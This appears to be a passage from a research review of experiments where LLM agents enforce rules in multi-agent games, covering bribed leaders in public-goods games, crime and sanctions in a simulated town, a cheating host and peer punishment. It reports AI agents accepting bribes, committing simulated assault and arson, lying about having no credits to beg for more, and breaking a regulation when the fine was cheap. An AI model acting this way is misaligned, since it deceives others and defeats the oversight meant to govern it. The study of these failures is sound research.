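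Each group of five agents played 15 rounds with the same leader throughout. Every agent received 10 points a round and decided how many to put into the pool. The leader then saw all the contributions and could fine the other four agents. Its budget for fines reset each round, so the leader lost nothing by fining, and the fined points left the game. The marginal per-capita return was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Strong leaders had three times the fining budget of weak ones.

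Baltaji and Varshney compared three settings:

- Nobody could pay anyone else.
- Members could offer points to the leader or to one another, with a private note attached.
- Members could make the same payments, but one of them followed a script. It contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round.

The leader accepted or rejected each offer before setting the fines, unlike in the human game, so it could keep a payment and still fine the payer. Any leniency towards payers was therefore the leader's own choice. The leader also held its post for the whole game, so it did not need the deals that candidates offered in the elections run by Seyedin and colleagues.

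Each setting ran with and without disclosure. Without it, members saw only their own results and payments. With it, they also saw what each player had contributed in past rounds, what each had offered the leader, whether the leader had accepted, and whom the leader had fined.

The prompts told all agents to maximize their own earnings. Self-interested leaders received no other goal. Dual-goal leaders also had a responsibility to maximize the group's combined earnings, and group-first leaders had to put the group's earnings ahead of their own if the two conflicted.

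All the unscripted agents in a group ran on the same small, cheap model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the model roughly matches the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 families, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* says its model is meant for fast, high-volume work. The results may not carry over to the larger models that a company might choose as enforcers.

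### What the groups earned

The table gives the average points a group earned per round. Each figure comes from 120 games, spread evenly over the three returns and two levels of leader power. A group in which nobody contributed or paid a fine would earn 50 points, and one in which everybody contributed everything would average 125.

| Model and leader | No payments, hidden | No payments, disclosed | Payments, hidden | Payments, disclosed | Scripted free rider, hidden | Scripted free rider, disclosed |
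|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, self-interested | 92.5 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, dual-goal | 84.8 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Luna, group-first | 97.2 | 98.3 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, self-interested | 83.3 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Haiku, dual-goal | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Haiku, group-first | 65.6 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

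Allowing payments lowered average earnings in all 12 comparisons. The fall was statistically significant in all six Luna comparisons but in only two of the six Haiku comparisons, both with self-interested leaders. Three of these eight significant results have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so any one of them could be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall in all 12 comparisons.

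Percentage changes in earnings understate the damage, because a group earns 50 points a round even if nobody cooperates. With disclosure, payments lowered the earnings of Luna groups under self-interested leaders by 20 percent, from 98.4 to 78.5, but lowered their gain from cooperating, the part above 50, by 41 percent.

### The price of leniency

Luna leaders fined free riders who had offered a payment much less than those who had not. The table shows the average fines without disclosure. The last column adds the cost of a one-point payment, the smallest a member could make.

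| Luna leader | Fine for a free rider who offers nothing | Fine for a free rider who makes an offer | Fine plus a one-point payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Dual-goal | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Group-first | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Suppose a member under a self-interested leader can contribute all 10 points or none. At a return of 0.5, contributing costs the member 5 points, which is less than the 7.7 points in fines for free riding without a payment, but more than the 2.8 points that free riding costs with a one-point payment to the leader. Contributing costs 7 points at a return of 0.3 and 3 at 0.7, so on these average fines, free riding with a bribe is the cheapest option at all three returns, though only barely at 0.7.

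The other leaders fined so little that bribes hardly affected whether free riding was worthwhile. Free riders who paid a group-first leader no bribe lost 2.3 points on average, less than they would have lost by contributing at any of the three returns. Members of these groups still contributed about 5 points each, so they were not simply choosing the option that lost them the fewest points.

Accepting bribes was also a poor bargain for the leader. At a return of 0.5, the leader received one point for excusing a member whose full contribution would have earned it five. After a self-interested leader rejected an offer, the member contributed an average of 2.9 points more in the next round, which was worth about 1.5 points to the leader. A greedy leader could have done better by taking the payment and fining the member anyway. Perhaps Luna leaders treated an accepted payment as a deal they should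 honour.

The gap in fines probably overstates how much leniency a payment bought. After escaping a fine, Luna members who had paid a self-interested leader went on paying and free riding in 75 percent of cases. Payments would therefore have been more common in groups whose leaders were already lenient, while members of strict groups stopped paying. To isolate the effect of payment, the researchers would have had to add offers at random.

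### How much of the loss was due to bribes?

Without disclosure, bribes were too rare to explain most of the fall in contributions. Luna members offered a self-interested leader only about 0.05 points per round on average. Offers were in whole points, so members offered a bribe in at most 5% of their decisions. Even if every member who offered a bribe would otherwise have contributed all 10 points, bribery could have lowered average contributions by only 0.5 points. Average contributions fell by 1.2 points, from 7.5 to 6.3.

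Haiku members almost never offered the leader anything, yet under self-interested leaders their contributions fell by 16 percent when payments became possible. The option alone may have changed how the agents played, because the prompt now described a game with private deals, which might have made selfish play seem more normal. Members could also pay one another, and the researchers did not test a setting in which members could pay each other but not the leader. The experiment therefore shows that allowing both kinds of payment reduced cooperation, but not that corrupt enforcement caused most of the reduction.

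### Other AI enforcers that took payments

Other models besides Luna have also been lenient toward those who pay them. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play the board game Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants carry goods past a sheriff who can inspect their bags or accept a bribe to let them through. Merchants who offered a bribe had contraband in 85 percent of their bags, compared with 29 percent for those who did not, so a sheriff who wanted to catch smugglers should have inspected bags that came with a bribe more often. GPT-5 mini inspected 20 percent of those bags and 36 percent of the others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 29 and 69 percent.

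Taking bribes is legal in this game, so it is not corruption in the usual sense, but it was often bad play. Although a bribe brought the sheriff slightly more gold on average than an inspection (3.96 against 3.16), a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff, and the richest player wins. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model across all the games He and colleagues tested, inspected 84 percent of bags that came with a bribe and ranked first in this game. Like the Luna leaders, the stronger models accepted a small immediate payment that worked against them.

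In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) looked for abuses of power in simulated governments of 21 to 28 agents, each playing an institution such as a treasury or a court. Another model read the transcripts and flagged abuses such as bribery, theft and favouritism. When the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reviewing model flagged abuse in none of ten runs under an elected parliament with a planning commission, one of ten under a concentrated executive, and six of ten under separate branches with courts and an audit office. With GPT-5 mini agents, the counts were three of ten, six of eight and five of twelve, in the same order.

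Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of a government usually matters more than the model. But they ran each setting only ten times, which is too few to rank the structures, and they counted a whole run as corrupt if a single passage was flagged. Still, Claude did worst under the government with the most formal checks, which is a reason not to assume that adding watchdog institutions will keep AI officials honest.

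### Why disclosure often made things worse

Disclosure did little harm when there were no bribes to reveal. Without payments, Luna groups earned slightly more with disclosure under all three kinds of leader. When payments were possible, Luna groups earned less with disclosure, but the drop was significant only under self-interested leaders, where it was 7 percent. When the group included the scripted free rider, disclosure lowered average earnings for both models under every kind of leader, and the drop was significant in five of the six cases.

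When payments became public, Luna members' payment offers to self-interested leaders quadrupled, and the fines those leaders imposed fell by 64 percent. Under disclosure, members who had paid such a leader and escaped a fine went on paying and free riding in 94 percent of cases. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that disclosure exposed both the corruption and the leader's failure to punish it. Everyone in the group could learn from one successful bribe that bribes worked, instead of having to try one to find out.

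The scripted free rider gives the clearest evidence for this explanation. Under self-interested leaders, the other Luna members contributed about 6.3 points each when its behaviour was hidden, as much as they had without it, but only 3.2 when everyone could see its behaviour. Their own offers to the leader were also 9 to 16 times as large when the behaviour was visible, depending on the leader's instructions.

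Disclosure lowered Haiku members' contributions from 5.2 to 4.3 points under self-interested leaders and from 2.2 to 1.4 under group-first ones. These members can't have been copying the bribes, since they hardly made any. Seeing another member contribute nothing may have been enough to discourage them, even if the leader punished that member. Baltaji and Varshney disclosed contributions, offers, responses and fines together, so we can't tell from their results which piece of information lowered contributions.

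Members also could not fine anyone, replace the leader or leave the group, so they could act on what they learned only by contributing less in protest. Disclosure might work better where members can vote out a leader who takes bribes. But players in the human game had no vote either, and full disclosure still raised contributions in three of four settings, so the lack of a remedy cannot be the whole explanation.

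Larger models can also do worse with more information. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had agents trade in small auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95 percent of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64 percent when they knew every value and cost exactly. Agents used the exact figures to hold out for better prices, so bids often stayed below asks.

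In a bartering game, however, disclosing exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72 to 86 percent and lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98 to 91 percent. Erdogan and colleagues disclosed private values rather than misconduct, so their experiments do not bear directly on bribery. The results still suggest that a host should test disclosure with the models it plans to use before relying on it.

### What one paying free rider cost

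Replacing an ordinary member with one that never contributes is bound to lower a group's earnings. At a return of 0.5, a member's contribution of 6 points returns a total of 15 to the group, so without it the group earns 9 points less. Baltaji and Varshney calculated this unavoidable loss for each condition and subtracted it from the actual loss. The remainder reflects how the leader and the other members reacted.

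| Model and leader | Total loss, hidden | Part due to reactions | Total loss, disclosed | Part due to reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, self-interested | 14.8% | 2.3 | 22.0% | 12.1 |
| Luna, dual-goal | 16.3% | 6.3 | 25.5% | 16.5 |
| Luna, group-first | 18.6% | 9.0 | 19.8% | 10.9 |
| Haiku, self-interested | 17.6% | 6.7 | 24.1% | 13.7 |
| Haiku, dual-goal | 16.9% | 6.7 | 22.6% | 12.9 |
| Haiku, group-first | 2.6% | −2.6 | 18.4% | 11.6 |

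The parts of the loss due to reactions are given in percentage points of earnings. Without disclosure, most of the loss in most groups came from the missing contribution. With disclosure, reactions accounted for more than half of the loss in every row. The free rider spent only one point a round to cause this.

### Did group-first leaders hold up?

Haiku groups under group-first leaders lost only 2.6 percent to the hidden free rider. The loss was not statistically significant and was smaller than the missing contribution alone should have caused. Baltaji and Varshney credit the leaders' moderate punishment. But these groups had little to lose, because their members were contributing only 1.9 points each before the free rider arrived. Telling Haiku leaders to put the group first seems to have lowered group earnings, which even without payments were 65.6 points a round, compared with 83.3 under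 self-interested Haiku leaders.

These groups were also the only ones that earned significantly more with disclosure when payments were possible. Their earnings rose by 9 percent, and their members' contributions rose from 1.9 to 2.8 points. They had almost no bribes to disclose. When disclosure instead revealed the scripted free rider, their earnings fell by 9 percent.

Groups with Luna's group-first leaders earned the most in all four conditions that allowed payments. With the scripted free rider present, disclosure reduced their earnings by only 3.5 percent, which was not significant. Baltaji and Varshney attribute this stability to larger contributions by the leaders themselves. The leaders still fined paying free riders less than others, but they made up for the weak enforcement with their own points. One leader can do this for a group of five but hardly for a population of thousands.

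### Integrity and calibration

Baltaji and Varshney conclude from these results that enforcement requires both integrity and calibration. Integrity means that private gains do not influence whom the leader punishes. Calibration means that the fines bring about enough cooperation to justify their cost to the group. Luna leaders mainly failed on integrity and Haiku leaders on calibration.

Calibration matters because the group loses every point that a leader fines. To make up for this loss, a fine of 5 points must raise later contributions by 10 points at a return of 0.3, but by only 2 points at a return of 0.7. When payments became possible, self-interested Haiku leaders raised their fines by 26 percent without disclosure and 35 percent with it, yet contributions fell, so their groups lost points to both fines and free riding.

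People also find it hard to punish well. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) tested punishment with 7,100 people under 360 sets of rules. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. LLM agents can make a more basic mistake. In the peer-punishment experiment in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, they often punished the most conspicuous contributor, starting before anyone had given them a reason to retaliate.

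The scripted free rider shows that integrity and calibration can be hard to tell apart. No fine could change its behaviour, and without disclosure no other member learned of its fines, so fining it only destroyed points. A well-calibrated leader would have stopped after a few rounds. But a leader that had sold its leniency would have behaved the same way, and a member who saw the free rider go unpunished could not have told which kind of leader it had. A leader could have helped to show that it was honest by rejecting the payment, and it would have given up only one point a round.

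### Is a corruptible enforcer worse than none?

Every group in the study had a leader, so the results can't show whether a leader who takes bribes is worse than no leader. All the averages are above the 50 points that a group earns when nobody contributes or pays a fine, but this doesn't prove that the leaders helped, because LLM agents often contribute without one. In the silent groups that Seyedin and colleagues ran without a manager, some models nearly always contributed and one never did. Nobody has reported how often Luna and Haiku would contribute in such groups.

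The answer isn't clear from theory either. Like the earlier model of corrupt punishers, *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019) finds that corruption can sometimes stabilize cooperation. In the simulation in *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (2013), severe central punishment kept most members cooperating, but cooperation declined once the researchers added a corrupt strategy. When central punishment was a tenth as severe, members who punished one another directly became common and largely sustained cooperation despite the corruption.

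Baltaji and Varshney's agents had no such fallback, because only the leader could fine and nobody could replace it. The scripted free rider never raised its bribe after a fine, so it may have been easier to handle than a real opponent. The published averages combine weak and strong leaders, so they don't show whether a larger budget for fines attracts more bribes, as it did among people.

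## A simulated town with sanctions, refusals and a host that cheats

Players in the bribery game could harm their group only by keeping points back. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave LLM agents many more ways to misbehave. Ten agents lived in a simulated town where they could punch and rob one another or set fire to buildings. The town had laws against this but nobody to enforce them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues later rebuilt the town to compare penalizing crimes with using software to block them, and to test what would happen if the party running the town cheated.

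### Laws without police

Each world ran for 15 days. The agents had professions, memories, more than 120 tools and a constitution that they could amend by vote. Their prompts and tool descriptions identified assault, theft and arson as crimes. An agent could file a complaint at the police station, but nothing happened when it did. The agents could punish an offender only by passing a proposal, for instance to remove it from the town, which required seven out of ten votes. Agents also lost energy constantly, had to spend credits to recharge, and died if their energy reached zero.

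Akkil and colleagues ran the same town with four different models, and with a mixture of all four.

| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Violence | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | Strong |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | Moderate |
| Mixture | 3 | Medium | Fragile |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | Low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | None |

They ran each world several times and saw the same broad outcome each time, but the figures come from a single run of each.

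Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reports that the Grok agents committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days. Agents died only when their energy ran out or the others voted to remove them, so the Grok agents could not have killed one another directly, despite what this wording suggests. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from the published logs that the Grok agents probably ran out of energy. Theft may have contributed by taking credits that the victims needed. But the GPT-5-mini agents died out with little violence, and all the Gemini agents survived a great deal of it, so a lack of policing does not explain which agents survived.

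In the mixed world, two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 crimes. One of them, Flora, twice burned down the home of Kade, an agent running on Claude. Kade had committed no crimes in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world it had no police to turn to, so it punished Flora on its own, with one threat and two thefts.

### The rebuilt town

Emergence AI, the company that built the original town, has not published the software that ran it, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues recreated the town from the published prompts, character profiles and logs. Their version had 39 tools, ran for two or three simulated days at a time and gave each agent one turn an hour. They used only Grok agents because the Grok world had the worst outcome in the original. The original Grok model was no longer available, so they used Grok 4.20 instead.

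The researchers ran four studies, totaling 79 main runs, and pre-registered each one by publishing their predictions and methods before starting. From the second study on, they made crime more rewarding, choosing the smallest reward that produced at least ten crimes a day in trial runs without enforcement. The amount of crime in the unpoliced town therefore partly reflects the reward they chose, so it doesn't show how Grok agents naturally behave.

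The agents could commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The main comparison was between four ways of dealing with them:

- **No enforcement.** Crimes went ahead and had no official consequences.
- **Sanctions with witness proof.** A victim or witness could report a crime. The software then decided at random whether the report was proven, using the rates at which police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action. The chance was 48.6 percent for intimidation but only 6.5 percent for arson. A proven report brought an immediate penalty.
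- **Sanctions with recorded proof.** Each agent's actions went into a digitally signed record, so any report of a real crime was certain to be proven.
- **Refusal.** Software checked every action before it took effect and rejected all four crimes.

The prompts told the agents truthfully which system they were under.

### Refusing crimes in advance

In the first two studies, no crimes occurred in any of the eight runs with refusal. The software rejected 124 attempts, 109 of them by an agent called Anchor. This was expected, because the agents could act only by calling tools and the software rejected every call to the four tools for committing crimes.

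Anchor kept trying to commit crimes even though they were refused. In one version of the first study, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one of those runs the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. A rule that blocks only the most common offence may therefore push agents towards another. Refusal also didn't keep every agent alive. In one of the first study's three refusal worlds, all but three agents ran out of energy and died. After the researchers made it easier for agents to stay charged, all five refusal worlds in the second study survived and their agents kept voting.

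The first study also tried signing every action without using the resulting record. Crimes averaged 8.7 per run, compared with 12.3 without signing. The unsigned runs ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, so this difference means little. A record alone apparently did not make the agents behave better.

### Sanctions and one persistent offender

The second study tested whether sanctions could replace refusal. The table adds up five runs of three days under each system.

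| System | All crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, witness proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions, recorded proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The town without enforcement had less crime than either town with sanctions, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had predicted it would have the most. The whole increase under sanctions came from Anchor, while crimes by the other nine agents fell by more than half with witness proof and by about three quarters with recorded proof.

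Sanctions may have deterred every agent except Anchor, but hardly through experience, since recorded proof led to only 11 penalties in five runs. If the effect is real, the other agents were probably responding to what the prompt said about enforcement. Chance is also a serious possibility, since one run under recorded proof had 2 crimes and another had 123.

Anchor's profile, copied from Emergence World, contained instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and listed physical confrontations as one way to do so, even though its official role, "conflict mediator", sounds like an enforcer's job. Anchor committed 90 percent of all crimes in the second study. In its recorded reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid, so a penalty is unlikely to deter an agent like this.

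Anchor's persistent offending required both its profile and a Grok model. In Emergence World's all-Claude town, an agent with the same profile committed no crimes and spent part of its first day proposing that all public research claims be testable. In the mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed 3 of the 237 crimes.

Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6 percent of their actions in the Grok-only world but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of better-behaved neighbours, but the mixed world had just three Grok agents, none with Anchor's profile. Part of the drop may therefore reflect which characters Grok was playing.

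Without enforcement, Anchor committed 80 percent of the crimes, and some of the rest may have been responses to it. Suspending Anchor a few times might therefore have achieved more than any number of fines. The rhesus macaque group whose top family was wounding other animals is a similar case, because the remedy there was also to remove the offenders. The researchers did not try removing Anchor.

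### Easier reporting

In the second study, victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime, so few of them did. Victims or witnesses reported 16 percent of crimes under witness proof and 4 percent under recorded proof. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere, and the share rose to about a third under both systems.

| Five runs of two days each | Witness proof | Recorded proof |
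|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |

The researchers largely built the gap between 42 and 92 percent into the simulation. They fixed the chance that witness proof would succeed, while recorded proof always succeeded if the reported crime had happened. The three reports that failed under recorded proof did not match any crime.

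The effect of better proof on the agents' behavior is less certain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues paired the runs by their random starting settings, and the run with recorded proof had less crime in four of the five pairs. If proof made no difference, a result at least this good would still turn up about one time in five. They attribute the reduction to the other nine agents rather than Anchor, but by their own counts Anchor accounts for 19 of the 36 fewer crimes. The other agents' crimes did fall by a much larger proportion, 61 percent compared with 15 percent for Anchor. The third study had no runs without enforcement, so we can't tell from it whether either kind of sanction was better than none.

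The evidence that penalties failed to stop Anchor is much stronger. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender committed its next crime a median of one hour later, on its next turn. Over the whole study, Anchor committed about one crime every two hours, so there is no sign that a penalty slowed it even briefly. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime from the same agent, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time for one.

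Reporting may also have been dangerous. In the second study, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents whose reports against them had been proven. In the third, they committed 32. The researchers call this retribution. Some of it probably was, but Anchor attacked other agents all the time, and 25 of the 61 crimes came from a single run. To establish retaliation, we would need to know whether Anchor attacked agents more often after they reported it than before. Still, the risk differs from the one in macaque policing, where powerful males could step into a fight because the others feared them. An agent gains no protection by reporting a crime.

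### Crime still paid

Hyland-Wood and colleagues offer a rough calculation for intimidation, the most common crime. Success brought the offender 80 points of Influence, a measure of standing that also raised its pay for work. A proven report cost it 210 points. Victims or witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalties were:

recorded proof: 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69

witness proof: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34

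Both are below 80, so offenders came out ahead on average, by 11 points with recorded proof and by 46 with witness proof. For crime to bring no average gain, offenders would have to be penalized at least 38 percent of the time (80 divided by 210). Agents would then have to report 38 percent of crimes with recorded proof, only slightly more than they did, and 78 percent with witness proof. Raising the penalty to about 243 points with recorded proof, or 500 with witness proof, would have had the same effect without any change in the reporting rate.

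The studies therefore tested sanctions that were, in theory, slightly too weak to deter a purely self-interested agent, even when proof was certain. Anchor's behaviour is thus not by itself evidence that agents ignore incentives. However, other results suggest that the agents weren't calculating what they could gain. The other nine had the same opportunity to profit from crime and seldom took it. When Influence was made to have no effect, crime was lower in three of six pairs of runs and higher in the other three. If the agents did not commit crimes to gain Influence, taking more of it away might not have stopped them either.

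Fines did work on the colluding firms in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Those agents were told to maximize profit, which the fines reduced, whereas Anchor was told to create conflict and its penalty was a loss of Influence. Perhaps a fine deters an LLM agent mainly when it takes away something the agent's prompt tells it to pursue. This would explain both results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

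Other tests also give mixed results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated rates of theft and assault fell as the researchers made punishment sound more severe to the model. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, however, the option to punish did not help the LLM agents, although it had raised final contributions by about 12 tokens in the original experiment with people.

A weak fine can even encourage violations. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A state regulation required an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated only the requirement, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed it. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34 percent of the time. The fine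 seems to have turned the prohibition into a price, and an unlikely fine of $2,400 costs less on average than paying $2,400 more for a certified supplier.

Five of the twelve models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, obeyed every time with or without the fine. Grok 4.1 Fast also wrecked its town in Emergence World, so how well an agent keeps rules evidently depends on its role as well as its model. One violent Grok character is therefore weak evidence of what sanctions would do in other populations.

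### Who watches the host?

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary central log would have worked as well as their signed record in those studies. The fourth study is the real test of both the signed record and the reliance on a single enforcer.

The researchers divided the ten agents among three organizations. Organization C had Anchor and three others, while A and B had three agents each. In half of the runs, C also hosted the platform, so it alone decided which actions to refuse, kept the only log and judged every report. Because C had its own agents in the town, it had a reason to play favourites even without a bribe.

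In the other runs, no organization was in charge. Each kept a copy of the signed record and checked it with its own software. The shared rules were written as a type, the term *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) uses for a short signed document that specifies which entries count and what each party may do. An agent's action took effect only if the software of every organization other than the agent's own accepted it. An accused agent's organization also had no say in whether a report against the agent was proven.

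The host, C, cheated according to a script. It let its own agents' crimes through and erased them from its log. Every four hours, it also had one of its agents falsely accuse a random member of A or B of intimidation. It applied the rules honestly to everyone else. C tried the same cheats under the shared record. Each row below is the total of five runs.

| Who checked | Did C cheat? | Crimes | Refused attempts | False accusations upheld |
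|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | No | 0 | 69 | – |
| C alone | Yes | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organization | No | 0 | 88 | – |
| Every organization | Yes | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host stopped all crime, just as the shared record did, so a single enforcer is enough when everyone can trust it. When the host cheated, Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organization. Agents filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none. Under the shared record, A's and B's software rejected every crime that C tried to approve, and no false accusation succeeded.

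The researchers treat these outcomes as checks that the simulation worked, since they follow from its design. For example, the host upheld all 55 false accusations because it was programmed to. The experiment is better read as showing how much one enforcer can do when it controls the refusals, the evidence and the verdicts. The other organizations lost their protection against crime and were also harmed by the penalty system, which imposed 55 sanctions on innocent agents.

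### Nobody corrected the host

Only the predictions about the other agents could have gone either way. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected members of A and B to stop filing useless complaints or to retaliate against C's agents, but neither happened. Members of A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had ever succeeded. They attempted 5 crimes against C's agents under the cheating host, compared with 6 under the honest one. No agent proposed removing any of C's members.

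This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a population of agents will notice a corrupt enforcer and replace it, though these agents had little chance to do so. They had been told in their prompts that the software refused crimes and that the record would prove any reported crime, which was false under the cheating host. They had two days to notice a problem. If the rebuilt town kept the original voting rule, the six members of A and B could not have removed anyone without a seventh vote from C's side. Even removing Anchor would not have stopped the cheating, because it was done by the operator's code and not by any agent in the town.

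A fairer test would tell the agents that the host might cheat, let them compare their complaints, and give them a way to move to another host. The macaque research doesn't help here, because nobody has studied a group whose enforcers protected some offenders and attacked innocent animals on false pretences.

### The price of checking everything

The shared record also has weaknesses that the scripted cheats did not test. An action needed the approval of every other organization, so a dishonest one could have blocked legitimate actions by its rivals, though C never tried this. With three organizations, each action needs two approvals, but with a thousand it would need 999, and one organization whose software was offline could hold up everyone else. A larger system would probably have to require approval from only some organizations, and then it would matter how many of those could collude.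 Every organization also holds a copy of every entry, which is a problem if agents handle private information.

The agents in these studies could not attack the record, the checking software or the simulation itself. This matters because agents have broken out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since two of them designed the record system and all three designed its rules. They published their code and data and reported every run, which makes their conclusions easier to check, but nobody outside the team has yet published an attempt to break the system.

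Refusal can hinder honest agents even when it works perfectly. In the town it removed 4 of 39 tools, and those four existed only for committing crimes. Real agents use the same tool for good and bad purposes. For example, a payment tool can settle a bill or bribe an official. The researchers did not measure how much refusal would hinder honest agents. They cite CaMeL, a defence for single agents. A system using it solved 77 percent of a set of benchmark tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

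Some harms involve no forbidden action. The all-Claude town in Emergence World had no punches, thefts or fires, yet it had the most confirmed deception of the five towns. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' claims against the credit records and found 18 messages in which an agent that still had credits begged for more, saying it had none left and would shut down. These messages came from only a few episodes, since an agent often sent the same plea to several others. Software that refuses theft would not have stopped them, because sending a message and giving away a credit are both allowed.

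## Alternatives to a few enforcers

When the host of the rebuilt town cheated, the agents that relied on it had no other safeguard. Researchers have also tested arrangements that depend less on an enforcer. Some let every agent punish or report the others, some rely on a few agents to persuade the rest, and some change the terms of a deal so that agents no longer gain by cheating.

### Letting every agent punish

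Peer punishment lets a group avoid depending on one enforcer, provided that members use it well. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether LLM agents would choose peer punishment and give up resources to use it.

Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward or punish one another or a group without these sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so no agent could single out a repeat offender.

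In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The figures for people come from the earlier experiment that the researchers based the game on.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
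| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
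| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The two o1 models free rode the most and chose the sanctioning group less than half the time. But o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined it and never free rode, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. O1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning each played only one game, while the others played five.

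Later evidence weakens the contrast further. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models nearly always defected in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Their prompts gave agents the goal of maximizing their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them none. An agent's instructions may therefore matter as much as its capacity to reason.

Punishment seems to have destroyed most of what GPT-4o-mini agents gained by cooperating. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total. An agent earns 40 tokens a round if nobody contributes or punishes, and each token of average contribution adds 0.6. Without punishment, GPT-4o-mini agents would therefore have earned about 48.9 tokens, but they earned 41.4. In its one game, o3-mini with high reasoning earned less than the 40 tokens it would have earned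 if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and earned the most.

Sanctions may not have produced the cooperation either. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed the most but gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, so perhaps they chose the sanctioning group because they were already inclined to cooperate. Games without a sanctioning group would have shown how much the option to punish affected cooperation, but the researchers did not run any.

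LLM agents also seem reluctant to set up peer punishment themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs across three settings. No run produced a rule under which agents would pay to punish one another. The agents proposed penalties, but left it to an overseer or the simulation software to impose them.

### Letting every agent report

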